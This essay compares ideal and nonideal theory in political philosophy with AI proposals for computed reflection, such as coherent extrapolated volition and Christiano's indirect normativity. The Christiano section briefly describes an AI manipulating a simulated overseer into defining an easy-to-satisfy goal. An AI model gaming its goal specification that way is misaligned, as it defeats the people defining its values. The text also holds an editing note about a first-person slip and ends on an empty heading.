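# Ideal and nonideal theory as a guide to computed reflection

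## Ideal theory, nonideal theory and computed reflection

Ideal theory is the part of political philosophy concerned with what perfect justice, or a perfectly just society, would be. Nonideal theory deals with what to do under injustice, noncompliance or bad conditions, with or without such an ideal in view. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how the two are related. Much of the argument is about whether a standard defined under perfect conditions can guide action under actual ones. Actual people break rules, lack information and live under institutions nobody would have designed. A description of a world free of these defects might be correct and still not help them decide what to do next.

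The same question arises for proposals that an AI work out what people would value if they knew more and had thought longer, and then act on the answer. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want under such conditions, where those wishes cohere. "Computed reflection" is a name for the general idea that an AI works out where reflection would lead, without people having to carry it out. The answer would be an idealized standard, one that depends on what people would choose or agree to under conditions better than the actual ones. Political philosophers have worked with such standards for decades and have raised many objections to them.

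### The original position

The most influential of these standards comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles for the main institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", a situation he calls the original position. The parties do not know their class, talents, generation or idea of a good life, or how rich or developed their society is. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and social organization. Since they cannot tell which principles would favor them, they have no basis for bargaining, and they all find the same arguments convincing. Rawls thinks they would choose two principles and give the first strict priority over the second. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only under fair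 equality of opportunity, and only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The parties in Rawls's original position never actually meet. For Rawls, to say that they would choose something is to say that rational deliberation under certain restrictions would reach a certain conclusion. Anyone can simulate that deliberation at any time by reasoning within the restrictions, and one person picked at random can stand in for all the parties. So the best-known ideal in modern political philosophy already has roughly the form of a calculation, in which the theorist sets the conditions and works out the result.

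Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry gives the standard reply that Rawls meant the agreement to help people find out what their present convictions commit them to, not to create new obligations. If the restrictions on the parties express what people already believe about fairness, they have reason to accept the resulting principles, whether or not they ever agreed to anything. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the choice of restrictions. Critics deny that Rawls chose well, and some think he left out relevant reasons, such as beneficence or knowledge of one's own final ends.

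### Rawls's two-part theory

Rawls splits the theory of justice into an ideal and a nonideal part. In the ideal part he looks for the principles of a "well-ordered" society, assuming that everyone complies with them (strict compliance), that circumstances are favorable, and that the general facts of human life stay as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry explains favorable circumstances by saying that citizens are not, for example, so hungry that they can no longer reason morally. Because of the third assumption, the theory has to suit human beings as they are. Rawls counts it against a conception of justice if people who grew up under it would not come to want to act on it.

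The nonideal part comes after the parties have settled on an ideal conception. Some of it concerns adjustments to natural limits and historical accidents, such as the lesser liberty of children. The rest concerns how to respond to injustice, including punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation for past wrongs. Rawls grants that these are the urgent matters, but his priority claim is that ideal theory must come first because it provides, he believes, "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives health care as an example of this order. A theorist first finds principles for citizens who can be productive over a complete life, and is then better placed to frame principles for the care of those with serious illnesses or disabilities.

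Rawls offers less argument for the priority claim than its wording suggests. Immediately after stating it, he says he will "assume" that a deeper understanding is available in no other way. Later he admits that the parties did not choose their principles with injustice in mind, so the principles may no longer hold where injustice is present. He also says that measuring departures from the ideal depends largely on intuition.

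Rawls gives an example of how his theory is meant to work when conditions are bad. Some city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. A just society has no slaves, but Rawls finds the treaty defensible as an advance on the existing custom, provided that the slavery is not hereditary and not too harsh. He expects the states to move on in time to exchanging prisoners. He reaches this verdict by taking up the position of those with the least liberty, which is part of his ideal theory. But a reader who had never heard of the original position could probably reach the same verdict by comparing the two customs. Much of the dispute between Rawls and his critics is over whether the ideal helps to decide such cases.

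For a long time few people examined the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory. As late as 2010, A. John Simmons observed in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* that the two largest recent books on Rawls, of 585 and 550 pages, mentioned it only in passing. Critics had begun to challenge ideal theory a few years earlier. Charles Mills attacked it as an ideology that distracts from real oppression, and Amartya Sen argued that people can rank the options before them without knowing what perfect justice is.

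### Three meanings of "ideal"

In some of the disagreements since then, writers have used the same name for different things. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three contrasts that they had tended to conflate.

One distinction is between full and partial compliance, which raises the question of what a person owes when others don't do their fair share of what justice requires. Valentini gives three cases. Sandra is very wealthy in an unjust society, and her fair share of giving would end poverty only if others gave too, which they don't. She could give much more with little sacrifice, so many people would say that she should. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week. More campaigners would bring reform sooner, but more effort from Hugh would hardly matter, so he may owe only his five hours. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but nobody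 else will turn up, and a lone protest would only make people hostile to him, so perhaps he owes less than his share. A theory built on full compliance can be used to work out the fair share in each case, but not to decide who should do more and who less. Valentini doubts that any master principle could settle this, and suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power, though most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as reasonable.

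Another contrast, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns how far facts about what is feasible should limit principles of justice. Critics have attacked Rawls from both sides of this question. G. A. Cohen held that principles of justice do not depend on facts at all, and so thought Rawls had relied on too many of them. Jeremy Waldron thought Rawls had left out a central fact, that reasonable people disagree about justice itself.

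The remaining contrast, between end-state and transitional theory, is about whether a theorist has to describe the best society or can recommend improvements without settling what the best would be.

A theory can be ideal in one of these senses and nonideal in another. Rawls's own theory assumes full compliance, is fairly realistic about human nature, and describes an end state. Showing that full compliance is a bad assumption therefore does not show that reformers can manage without a long-term goal. Valentini does not discuss AI, but one can infer that two objections to computed reflection are separate in the same way, so that answering one does not answer the other. The first is that actual people would not behave as their idealized selves would. The second is that nobody needs to know the end point of reflection to choose a sensible next step.

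### Benchmark, target and gauge

The ideal's purpose also matters. In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, a short survey in the Cambridge Elements series, Barrett (2026) distinguishes three practical roles an ideal might play, each with some basis in Rawls's text.

- As a **benchmark**, an ideal measures how good actual or possible arrangements are. Someone uses it this way who calls one country more just than another because it falls less far short of full equality of opportunity.
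- As a **target**, it is a long-term goal of reform. Civil rights campaigners use it this way when they judge each campaign by whether it leads toward a society with no racial hierarchy.
- As a **gauge**, it helps people judge which responses to injustice are permissible. An example is the view that citizens of a nearly just society may resist only by peaceful civil disobedience, while victims of severe injustice may go further.

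Barrett argues that there is little use asking whether full compliance is a good assumption until someone has said what the theory is for. A theorist who only wants a benchmark to measure against may assume that everyone complies, because nobody needs to be able to reach a benchmark. The same assumption can be a serious fault when the theory sets a target, because there is little sense in giving up present improvements for a goal that nobody can attain. Barrett, an open critic of ideal theory, concludes that an ideal can sometimes help in each of the three roles but is essential to none of them.

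### Who does the reflecting

An idealized standard for humanity's values could come from people rather than a machine. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity reflect on its values over a very long time, in what they call the long reflection. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay by a critic, describes MacAskill's version in three steps. Humanity first reduces existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent ruin, to a very low level. It then avoids irreversible decisions, such as settling other star systems, while it tries to work out what it ought to do. It acts on the result only after that.

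Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the idea "spectacularly bad", quotes several in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*: centuries or more from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

The order of the steps raises a problem of its own. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the objection that nobody could remove nearly all existential risk without first making large and irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Against a strict two-stage plan this looks to me-

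(Correction: the last sentence slipped into the first person and should be deleted. The paragraph ends as follows.)

This objection is strong against a strict two-stage plan but weaker against a looser one. *For A Deep Reflection*, a later defense, says that Ord did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal. It also grants that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and argues only that people should reflect before private actors transform the universe by accident.

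Computed reflection would replace centuries of argument with an estimate of where the argument would end. This is attractive because nobody would have to keep the world stable for long. But people who take part in a long reflection hear the arguments and change their minds, or refuse to, and those alive at the end act on views they hold themselves. If an AI computes the result, people's views stay as they were, and the AI acts on the ideal views despite the gap between those and people's actual views.

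Barrett does not discuss computed ideals, so the roles they would play can only be inferred from his account. A computed ideal would be a target, because the AI would be trying to bring about what people would want after reflection. It would probably also be a benchmark, since the AI has to compare its options and closeness to the ideal is a tempting measure. When a philosopher publishes an ideal, voters and officials can accept it as a benchmark and reject it as a target. They could not do this with an AI that acts directly on its own output unless its designers gave them a way to.

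The role of gauge is the most doubtful. If Rawls is right, a correct prediction that people would approve of an action after ideal reflection does not by itself permit an AI to impose it on those who can still decide for themselves. In discussing paternalism, which raises a closely related question, Rawls allows others to do for a person what that person would do if rational, but only when the person cannot look after his own good. The person's later acceptance is not enough. Rawls imagines two people of sound mind with different religious beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view against their wishes. He holds that their eventual acceptance would not be sufficient to justify the process.

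## How idealized reflection is specified as a target for AI

Designers who want an AI to act on people's reflective values must specify whose attitudes to start from, how to improve those attitudes, how to combine the results, and what the AI should do with the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach "indirect normativity". As Pablo explains in *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, designers specify the AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down themselves.

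For a single person, there is a compact version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a website of explanatory essays about AI and mathematics. Let U(w) be how good the person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U, given that it takes that action:

E[U(w) | do(a)]

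The formula works equally well with a sensible or an absurd process of reflection, so nearly all the difficulty is in describing the process.

### The improvements

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and he calls what Fred would have asked for with better knowledge Fred's volition. To get from the decision to the volition, an AI would need a model of Fred's mind and a procedure for extrapolating from it. Yudkowsky wrote that at this point the AI does "something complicated". He had no such procedure, but he described what it should achieve.

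People would know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. They would also think faster. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method after another week's thought. People would also be more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", because someone who did all this thinking alone would miss the social influences that make people kinder.

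Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, changes the list slightly. People would know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments at the AI's speed, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, but growing up together is no longer included. The companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, restricts the extrapolation to valid arguments, because some things change people's minds without giving them any reason to. For example, a superintelligence might find a pattern of rotating spirals that does this to a human brain. What makes an argument valid depends on conditions that people would themselves endorse. The restriction is sensible, but the AI cannot finish the extrapolation without some of the judgments that the extrapolation was supposed to supply.

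Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust a result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person. At short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should stay at short distance, because they predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives, but he allowed an AI to go further.

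### Whose wishes count, and how they combine

Yudkowsky would include every living human in the extrapolation. He reasons that the programmers have no special right to decide for everyone, and tests this by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world, so he follows the same advice.

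Arbital's case for leaving out other mammals is less straightforward. If people ought to care about animals, the extrapolated humans will find this out and protect them, whereas building in animals' wishes from the start could make a mistake permanent. But as Arbital admits, the same reasoning would let the programmers extrapolate only themselves and trust their improved selves to care about everyone else. The remaining argument is political. Living people can object to being left out, and "everyone alive" is a simple place to draw the line. One reader comments that people could just as well argue for weights based on present influence, or for counting the dead or future generations. Equal weights would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems a poor way to prevent a fight over the technology. This objection is serious because the case for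 equal weights now rests largely on avoiding conflict.

Yudkowsky would have the AI judge agreement by how many people share a wish, how firmly they hold it and how clear they are about it, rather than simply count votes. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. In Arbital's example, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals prevails because hardly anyone else cares much.

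Giving weight to strong wishes has a danger, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out and Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 addition to the Arbital article. Suppose representatives of everyone's wishes bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create a heaven, and the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining should not start from such a lottery.

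Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should mostly hold back. If humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it should keep the options open and wait. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent their destruction, but people would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no". For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

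Arbital advises suspecting the definition if people's wishes did not cohere on anything, since surely most people would still not want to be destroyed if they knew more. That is probably true. But designers who reject a definition because its results look wrong are relying on their own unimproved judgment. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed might only be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

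### What the AI does with the answer

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, not a plan for running the world. The AI would use it to find out what people want in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says the job is to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and write new code that has the most coherent support among them.

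This is also why he rejected a separate extrapolation for each individual. People who began with a collective procedure could later switch to individual ones. But individuals acting separately could not change the rules governing how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

The same concern led him to make his own safeguards optional, though they are the most reassuring part of the proposal. Within the 2004 essay, he decided that the rules about a cautious "yes" and an easy "no" might make it too hard to replace a bad first procedure. He moved them to a list of features that people might later choose, and said the starting procedure might include them only if they did not get in the way.

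Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify a present-day judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. Arbital describes a more elaborate check: the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors can veto the result for everyone. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power, and after a second veto it would shut down. Even with this check, Arbital does not recommend CEV for anyone's first advanced AI.

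### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried instead to state a goal precisely enough that nobody would have to interpret words such as "knew more". In outline, he starts with a mathematical model of a particular human mind and places it in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power and time to think. The AI's goal is whatever values that mind eventually settles on. The AI need not run this process. It can reason about the likely result, much as a mathematician can estimate a sum without adding up every term.

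Yudkowsky describes the qualities that improved people should have, while Christiano describes a situation and lets the person in it decide which improvements to make. This makes Christiano's target much better defined, but the result depends entirely on the person and the environment that the designers choose. His target also has no counterpart to Yudkowsky's rule about leaving divergent matters alone, because the deliberation has to end in some answer, which the AI then pursues.

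A commenter in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the idea, suggested that the person in the hypothetical environment might work out how the AI would behave and answer accordingly. The AI might then choose its behavior so that this person would define a goal that is easy to satisfy, even though the two never have any contact. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

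### Ideal observers and fully informed selves

Philosophers had worked with similar definitions for decades. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake or strong emotions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The idea has roots in Adam Smith's "impartial spectator". Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* builds a less demanding version from Smith's account.

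In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Arbital lists Railton's theory among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this family for machine ethics in 2012. Like Railton's theory, CEV starts from actual people and their own wishes, but it has them develop together. It gets something like Firth's impartiality by including everyone.

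David Sobel doubted that one person could be fully informed about every life open to them. For example, the experience of living in a closed religious community may depend partly on never having seriously considered another life, and nobody can have that experience while remembering the alternatives. Sobel also worried that a perfected self might see the actual person's life as people now see life with severe brain damage, and wish that person dead. A reader of the Arbital article suggests limiting the better self to knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time. This would help, but it would make the adviser much less ideal.

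Connie Rosati questions the authority of a person's fully informed successor. Information changes people, and how it changes them depends on their character and the order in which they learn things. The successor might be so different that the actual person has no reason to accept her verdict. Railton can reply that the successor says what she would want for the actual person, not for herself, but this does not explain why the actual person should listen to her.

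David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why anyone who thinks that values depend on attitudes should appeal to improved attitudes rather than actual ones. People who want to know the time ask someone with a good watch because there is a correct time for the watch to track. If there is no independent truth about value, improved attitudes have nothing to track, and the improvements look arbitrary. One answer is that people already take better-informed judgments more seriously. Enoch replies that they may do this because they think there is something to get right. Sobel later defended idealizing by arguing that people want an option for what it is really like, and better information lets them respond to that. This explains the case of Fred and the diamond well, but not why a less hateful Fred should overrule the actual one.

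### Carlsmith's three problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had treated a view of this kind as his best guess about value, has pressed the point further. One problem he raises is circularity, since facts alone do not determine which process of reflection is the right one. If a person's present attitudes determine it, the person can be torn or mistaken about processes too. If improved attitudes determine it, someone has to say which changes count as improvements. The improved person's endorsement of the process doesn't help, because a successfully brainwashed person would also endorse the brainwashing.

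Another problem is indeterminacy. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it, and may end up with different values depending on the answer. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with incomprehensible patterns of light and thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Nothing obvious settles whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

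The remaining problem, passivity, arises when people treat their ideal self as the authority on what to do. Suppose the rule is to do whatever one would do with full information. The rule would give no guidance to someone who had full information, and that person would still have to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that they could reject their ideal self even if every process led to the same one.

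Defenders can hope that most reasonable processes lead to similar results, though this is disputed. They can also accept some vagueness. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake according to almost any version he consulted. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might settle into different end points, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That may be reasonable, but it relies on a present judgment about what is nice to decide which end points are acceptable.

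### Two trusted procedures and one farm

Suppose Ana owns a farm that her family has worked for four generations. A buyer has offered a high price, and the offer expires on Friday. She asks an AI to do what she would want after proper reflection, and she trusts two ways of reflecting. One is to spend a year alone, vividly imagining every life that the money could save, and the other is to spend the year talking with relatives and neighbors whose judgment she respects. Both give her the same facts. She would sell the farm and give the money away after the year alone, but she would keep the farm after the year of conversation.

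More facts cannot break the tie, because neither Ana lacks any. Asking the two improved Anas does not help either, because one thinks the conversations dulled her concern for strangers and the other thinks the solitary year overwhelmed her loyalties. The AI could predict the effect of both years in sequence, but if the later year always had more influence, their order would decide the result. The present Ana might favor conversation because she already hopes to keep the farm. She is entitled to do so, but then her unimproved attachment would decide the result.

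A defect in one procedure would be a better tie-breaker. If Ana's brother had swayed the conversations with flattery that would have worked for any conclusion, both improved Anas could agree to discount those conversations. But there may be no such defect. Yudkowsky would advise leaving the matter open, but that is impossible here because doing nothing until Friday means keeping the farm. Under Christiano's definition, the designers would have decided the outcome, probably without knowing it, when they chose whether to include other people in the environment. Probably the best the AI can do is tell Ana about both results before Friday and let her choose.

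### The comparison with Rawls

Rawls's original position is a specification of the same kind. Rawls also gave a full-information account of a person's good, defining it as the plan of life the person would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. However, he put the parties who choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know who they are. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people know exactly who they are, and he relies on their growth and on combining their wishes to keep the result fair.

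The other large difference is the world that the idealized people choose for. Rawls's parties choose for a well-ordered society, in which everyone complies. Yudkowsky and Christiano idealize only the people who choose, and the AI acts in the world as it is. A familiar complaint against Rawls is that principles for a compliant society may mislead in an unjust one. One can infer that this complaint does not apply directly to Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals, because well-informed choosers would know that actual people cheat and would allow for it.

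The people who have to live with the result of idealized reflection have not gone through it themselves. Rawls requires his principles to win the support of the people who grow up under them. The closest requirement in CEV is Yudkowsky's rule that a wish should count for less the harder it is to explain to the people who supposedly have it, which is one of the rules he made optional.

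## Leaving details out versus assuming falsehoods

The parties in Rawls's original position know less than any actual person, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated people know far more. Although both groups are naturally called idealized, Onora O'Neill's *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989) distinguishes abstraction from idealization. A theorist who abstracts leaves out some feature of people, so that the argument doesn't depend on whether they have it. A theorist who idealizes makes an argument that depends on people having a feature they lack.

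O'Neill's own case against deception is an example of abstraction. She asks which principles everyone in a group could adopt if they have to deal with one another, without saying how clever, informed or independent they are. A principle of deceiving others fails this test because, if everyone adopted it, nobody would trust anybody and deception would stop working. The argument applies to anyone who could deal with other people, because it does not depend on their having any particular abilities beyond that.

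O'Neill's example of idealization comes from Rawls. He needed the parties in the original position to care about later generations, so he suggested thinking of them as heads of families. O'Neill points out that this assumes a form of family in which one member can justly speak for the rest, rather than just leaving out a detail. Where a husband's and wife's interests conflict, the assumption may well be false, and Rawls has then skipped the question of whether the family itself is just.

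O'Neill objects only to idealization, for a logical reason. An argument that leaves out people's height holds for people of any height, but an argument that assumes people are fully informed and perfectly consistent holds only for people who are. No one is, though she allows that shoppers and gamblers may come close. For everyone else, the reasoning "simply does not apply". She adds that theorists who overlook such a premise tend to treat the people who fit it worst as defective. For example, a poor woman who supports several children is not independent in the way the theory assumes, and the theorist is tempted to see this as a fault in her instead of in the theory.

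O'Neill's objection does not by itself rule out computed reflection. "Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was" is true even though Fred does not know, so an AI can rely on it without assuming anything false about him. This suggests that the objection matters later, if the AI adopts a plan that would work only if actual people were as knowledgeable or patient as their improved selves.

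O'Neill's alternative is harder for computed reflection to meet. She asks whether the people living under an arrangement could actually refuse or renegotiate the parts of it that could be different. She asks this instead of what ideally rational people would consent to, or what people in bad situations do consent to, since the weak will agree to almost anything. Even if an AI predicts people's wishes correctly, that does not give them the power to refuse or renegotiate.

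### Mills on whom the assumptions favor

The best-known attack on idealization is "Ideal Theory as Ideology" (2005), which Mills (2017) reprinted in *Black Rights/White Wrongs*. Mills builds on O'Neill and adds a comparison with physics. A physicist can treat a smooth, Teflon-coated plane in a vacuum as frictionless and get nearly the right answer. It would be absurd to treat a Velcro-covered plane this way, and anyone who wanted to make it slippery would first have to study the Velcro. So whether the ideal is a good place to start depends on how close the actual thing is to it, and Mills thinks human history has been nowhere near the ideal.

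He lists six features of ideal theory, and says that theorists rely on some or all of them:

- People are separate and equal individuals, with no relations of domination between them.
- They have abilities that even the privileged lack.
- The theory has little or nothing to say about oppression, past or present.
- The family, the economy and the legal system work as they should.
- People see their society clearly, apart from some selfish bias and the ordinary difficulty of understanding the world.
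- Everyone complies with the principles of justice.

According to Mills, these assumptions favor middle- and upper-class white men, who are heavily overrepresented among philosophers. Their lives come closest to the model, so they are the least likely to notice how it differs from reality. He does not suspect a conspiracy. Women gain nothing from a theory that treats the family as already just, nor do Black people from one that leaves out white supremacy.

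Knowing who benefits from an assumption is not enough to tell whether it is a bad one. Mills first rejects the arguments for ideal theory and then uses privilege to explain why the theory is popular, so those arguments have to fail for other reasons.

His better argument is that the assumptions prevent people from noticing wrongs. For years, cartoons in men's magazines showed bosses chasing secretaries around desks. Feminists had to develop the concept of sexual harassment before people could recognize this as a wrong that made workplaces hostile to women. A theorist who assumes that workplaces function as they should has no reason to develop such a concept.

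A defender might reply that the principle of equal rights already condemned harassment, and that people only had to apply it. Mills answers that if the inference were so easy, it is strange that nearly every male philosopher until recent decades failed to include women as equals. He also cites Susan Moller Okin, who argued that women often find it harder than men to leave a marriage because they have given up careers to raise children. Seeing this takes knowledge of actual families, because nobody could deduce it from the concept of equality. For Mills, a theorist who lets such knowledge guide the theory is already doing nonideal theory.

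An AI with full information would have that knowledge, so computed reflection seems to handle this better than Rawls's theory does. But Mills thinks that what people notice depends on their concepts and interests as well as their information. If he is right, extrapolated people would need more than additional facts.

O'Neill does not object to omissions as such, yet silence about oppression, the item on the list that seems to trouble Mills most, is an omission rather than a falsehood. Mills wants abstractions such as "patriarchy", which leave out a great deal but keep what matters about the situation they describe, so somebody has to judge what matters. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, objects from Mills's own side of the debate that his notion pays too little attention to the power relations that influence such judgments.

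It can also be unclear whether a theorist has omitted something or denied it. A theorist whose model of citizens never mentions race might be leaving race out, or might be assuming a society without it. Which one it is often depends on how the theorist uses the model. The distinction between omissions and falsehoods is still useful, but it is not the same as the distinction between harmless and harmful assumptions.

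### Whether the conclusion survives

Scientists also assume things they know to be false. *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization* defends Rawls on these grounds. Rawls assumes full compliance to get a clear view of what justice requires, not because he thinks it true or even nearly true. He leaves noncompliance to the nonideal part of the theory. This division of labor is reasonable as long as someone works out the nonideal part and the original results still hold afterward, though Rawls was not sure they would.

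Physicists have ways of checking. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use the name "de-idealization" for the process of justifying a model that contains known distortions. They cite a principle from the philosopher of physics John Earman, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations do. The ideal gas law is a simple case:

PV = nRT

Here P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and exerted no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions, with a number a for the forces and a number b for the room:

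(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

If a and b are both zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. For a real gas they are not zero, but they make little difference at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists know where they can trust the simpler law. They also know that the simpler law, unlike the van der Waals equation, doesn't predict that a gas can turn into a liquid.

Luo and Chua argue that de-idealization only requires showing that a model is close to something more realistic in the respects that matter for the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how people swing their arms when they walk, but it is useless for studying facial expressions. Some philosophers think that de-idealization asks too much, because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare a model with. Luo and Chua agree that nobody has one, but argue that nobody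 needs one.

Physicists can test whether a result depends on an idealization even when there is no number to adjust. The early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and for a long time physicists suspected that the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down, came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities without it. Physicists can also check a model against measurements, though Luo and Chua give little weight to a single success and look for predictions that keep getting closer to the measurements as physicists refine the model.

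Luo and Chua write only about physics, so applying their account to computed reflection is an inference. Designers could relax an assumption and see whether the AI's answer changes, for example by modeling ten years of reflection instead of unlimited time. They could also compare answers under quite different definitions, such as Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. Checking against measurements is much harder, because nobody has observed the end of ideal reflection. The nearest substitute might be to predict how a month of study will change someone's mind, then compare the prediction with what they think afterward. A long run of correct predictions would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence about what happens after a thousand years.

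Small departures from an ideal can also have large effects. Luo and Chua mention that physicists cannot treat flat spacetime as the limit of a slightly curved one in every respect, because the energy jumps at the limit instead of changing smoothly. The problem may be worse for social arrangements, because the second-best theorem in economics holds that when one condition of an ideal fails, meeting more of the others can do harm.

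### Sorting assumptions by their purpose

Earman's principle is a good test for approximations, but some false assumptions in political philosophy are not approximations. Barrett avoids the word "idealization" because writers use it in so many ways, and instead sorts assumptions by why the theorist makes them.

A perfection assumption describes something good that an ideal society must have. Barrett reads Rawls's assumption of full compliance this way, since a society where people break just rules is for that reason not perfectly just. A scope assumption limits where the theory applies, as when Rawls sets aside societies too poor to achieve justice. A feasibility assumption reflects limits on what is possible, such as fixed human psychology. A simplifying assumption makes the work easier without, the theorist hopes, changing the result much. Rawls makes one when he assumes that a society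 has no contact with others. That assumption may suit a benchmark, but Barrett remarks that only an extreme isolationist would make such a society a target.

In *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"*, McPherson and Plunkett (2023) find so many uses of the two terms that they recommend dropping both and instead discussing the merits of particular idealizations in particular contexts.

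Barrett's categories are helpful because each calls for a different test. A conclusion that changes when a theorist relaxes a simplifying assumption indicates a problem, but such a change may be expected when the theorist relaxes a perfection assumption. For example, a verdict reached under threat often differs from one reached freely, and this is no objection to assuming freedom. The table applies the categories to five common clauses of an idealized reflection. Barrett does not discuss these clauses, so the sorting is an inference.

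| Clause | Likely purpose | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Simplification: designers need not list the relevant facts | Supply only some of the facts and see whether the answer changes |
| Unlimited time | Simplification: designers need not choose a stopping point | Compare the answers after one, ten and a hundred years |
| No coercion | Perfection: an answer given under threat has no authority | Ask what counts as a threat |
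| No self-deception | Perfection: people should face what they already know | Ask who decides what counts as self-deception |
| Equal voice | Perfection if the reason is fairness; simplification if the reason is to avoid arguing over weights | Ask whether equal weights are fair; if they are only convenient, vary them |

Some of these are debatable. Someone who thinks that more information always improves a judgment would call full information a perfection assumption, and would not be troubled if the answer changed with fewer facts. Designers should therefore give their reason for each clause, because without it nobody can tell which results would count against the clause.

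None of the five is a feasibility assumption, so nothing in this list keeps the reflecting person within the limits of a human mind.

### Measuring the distance from a fair world

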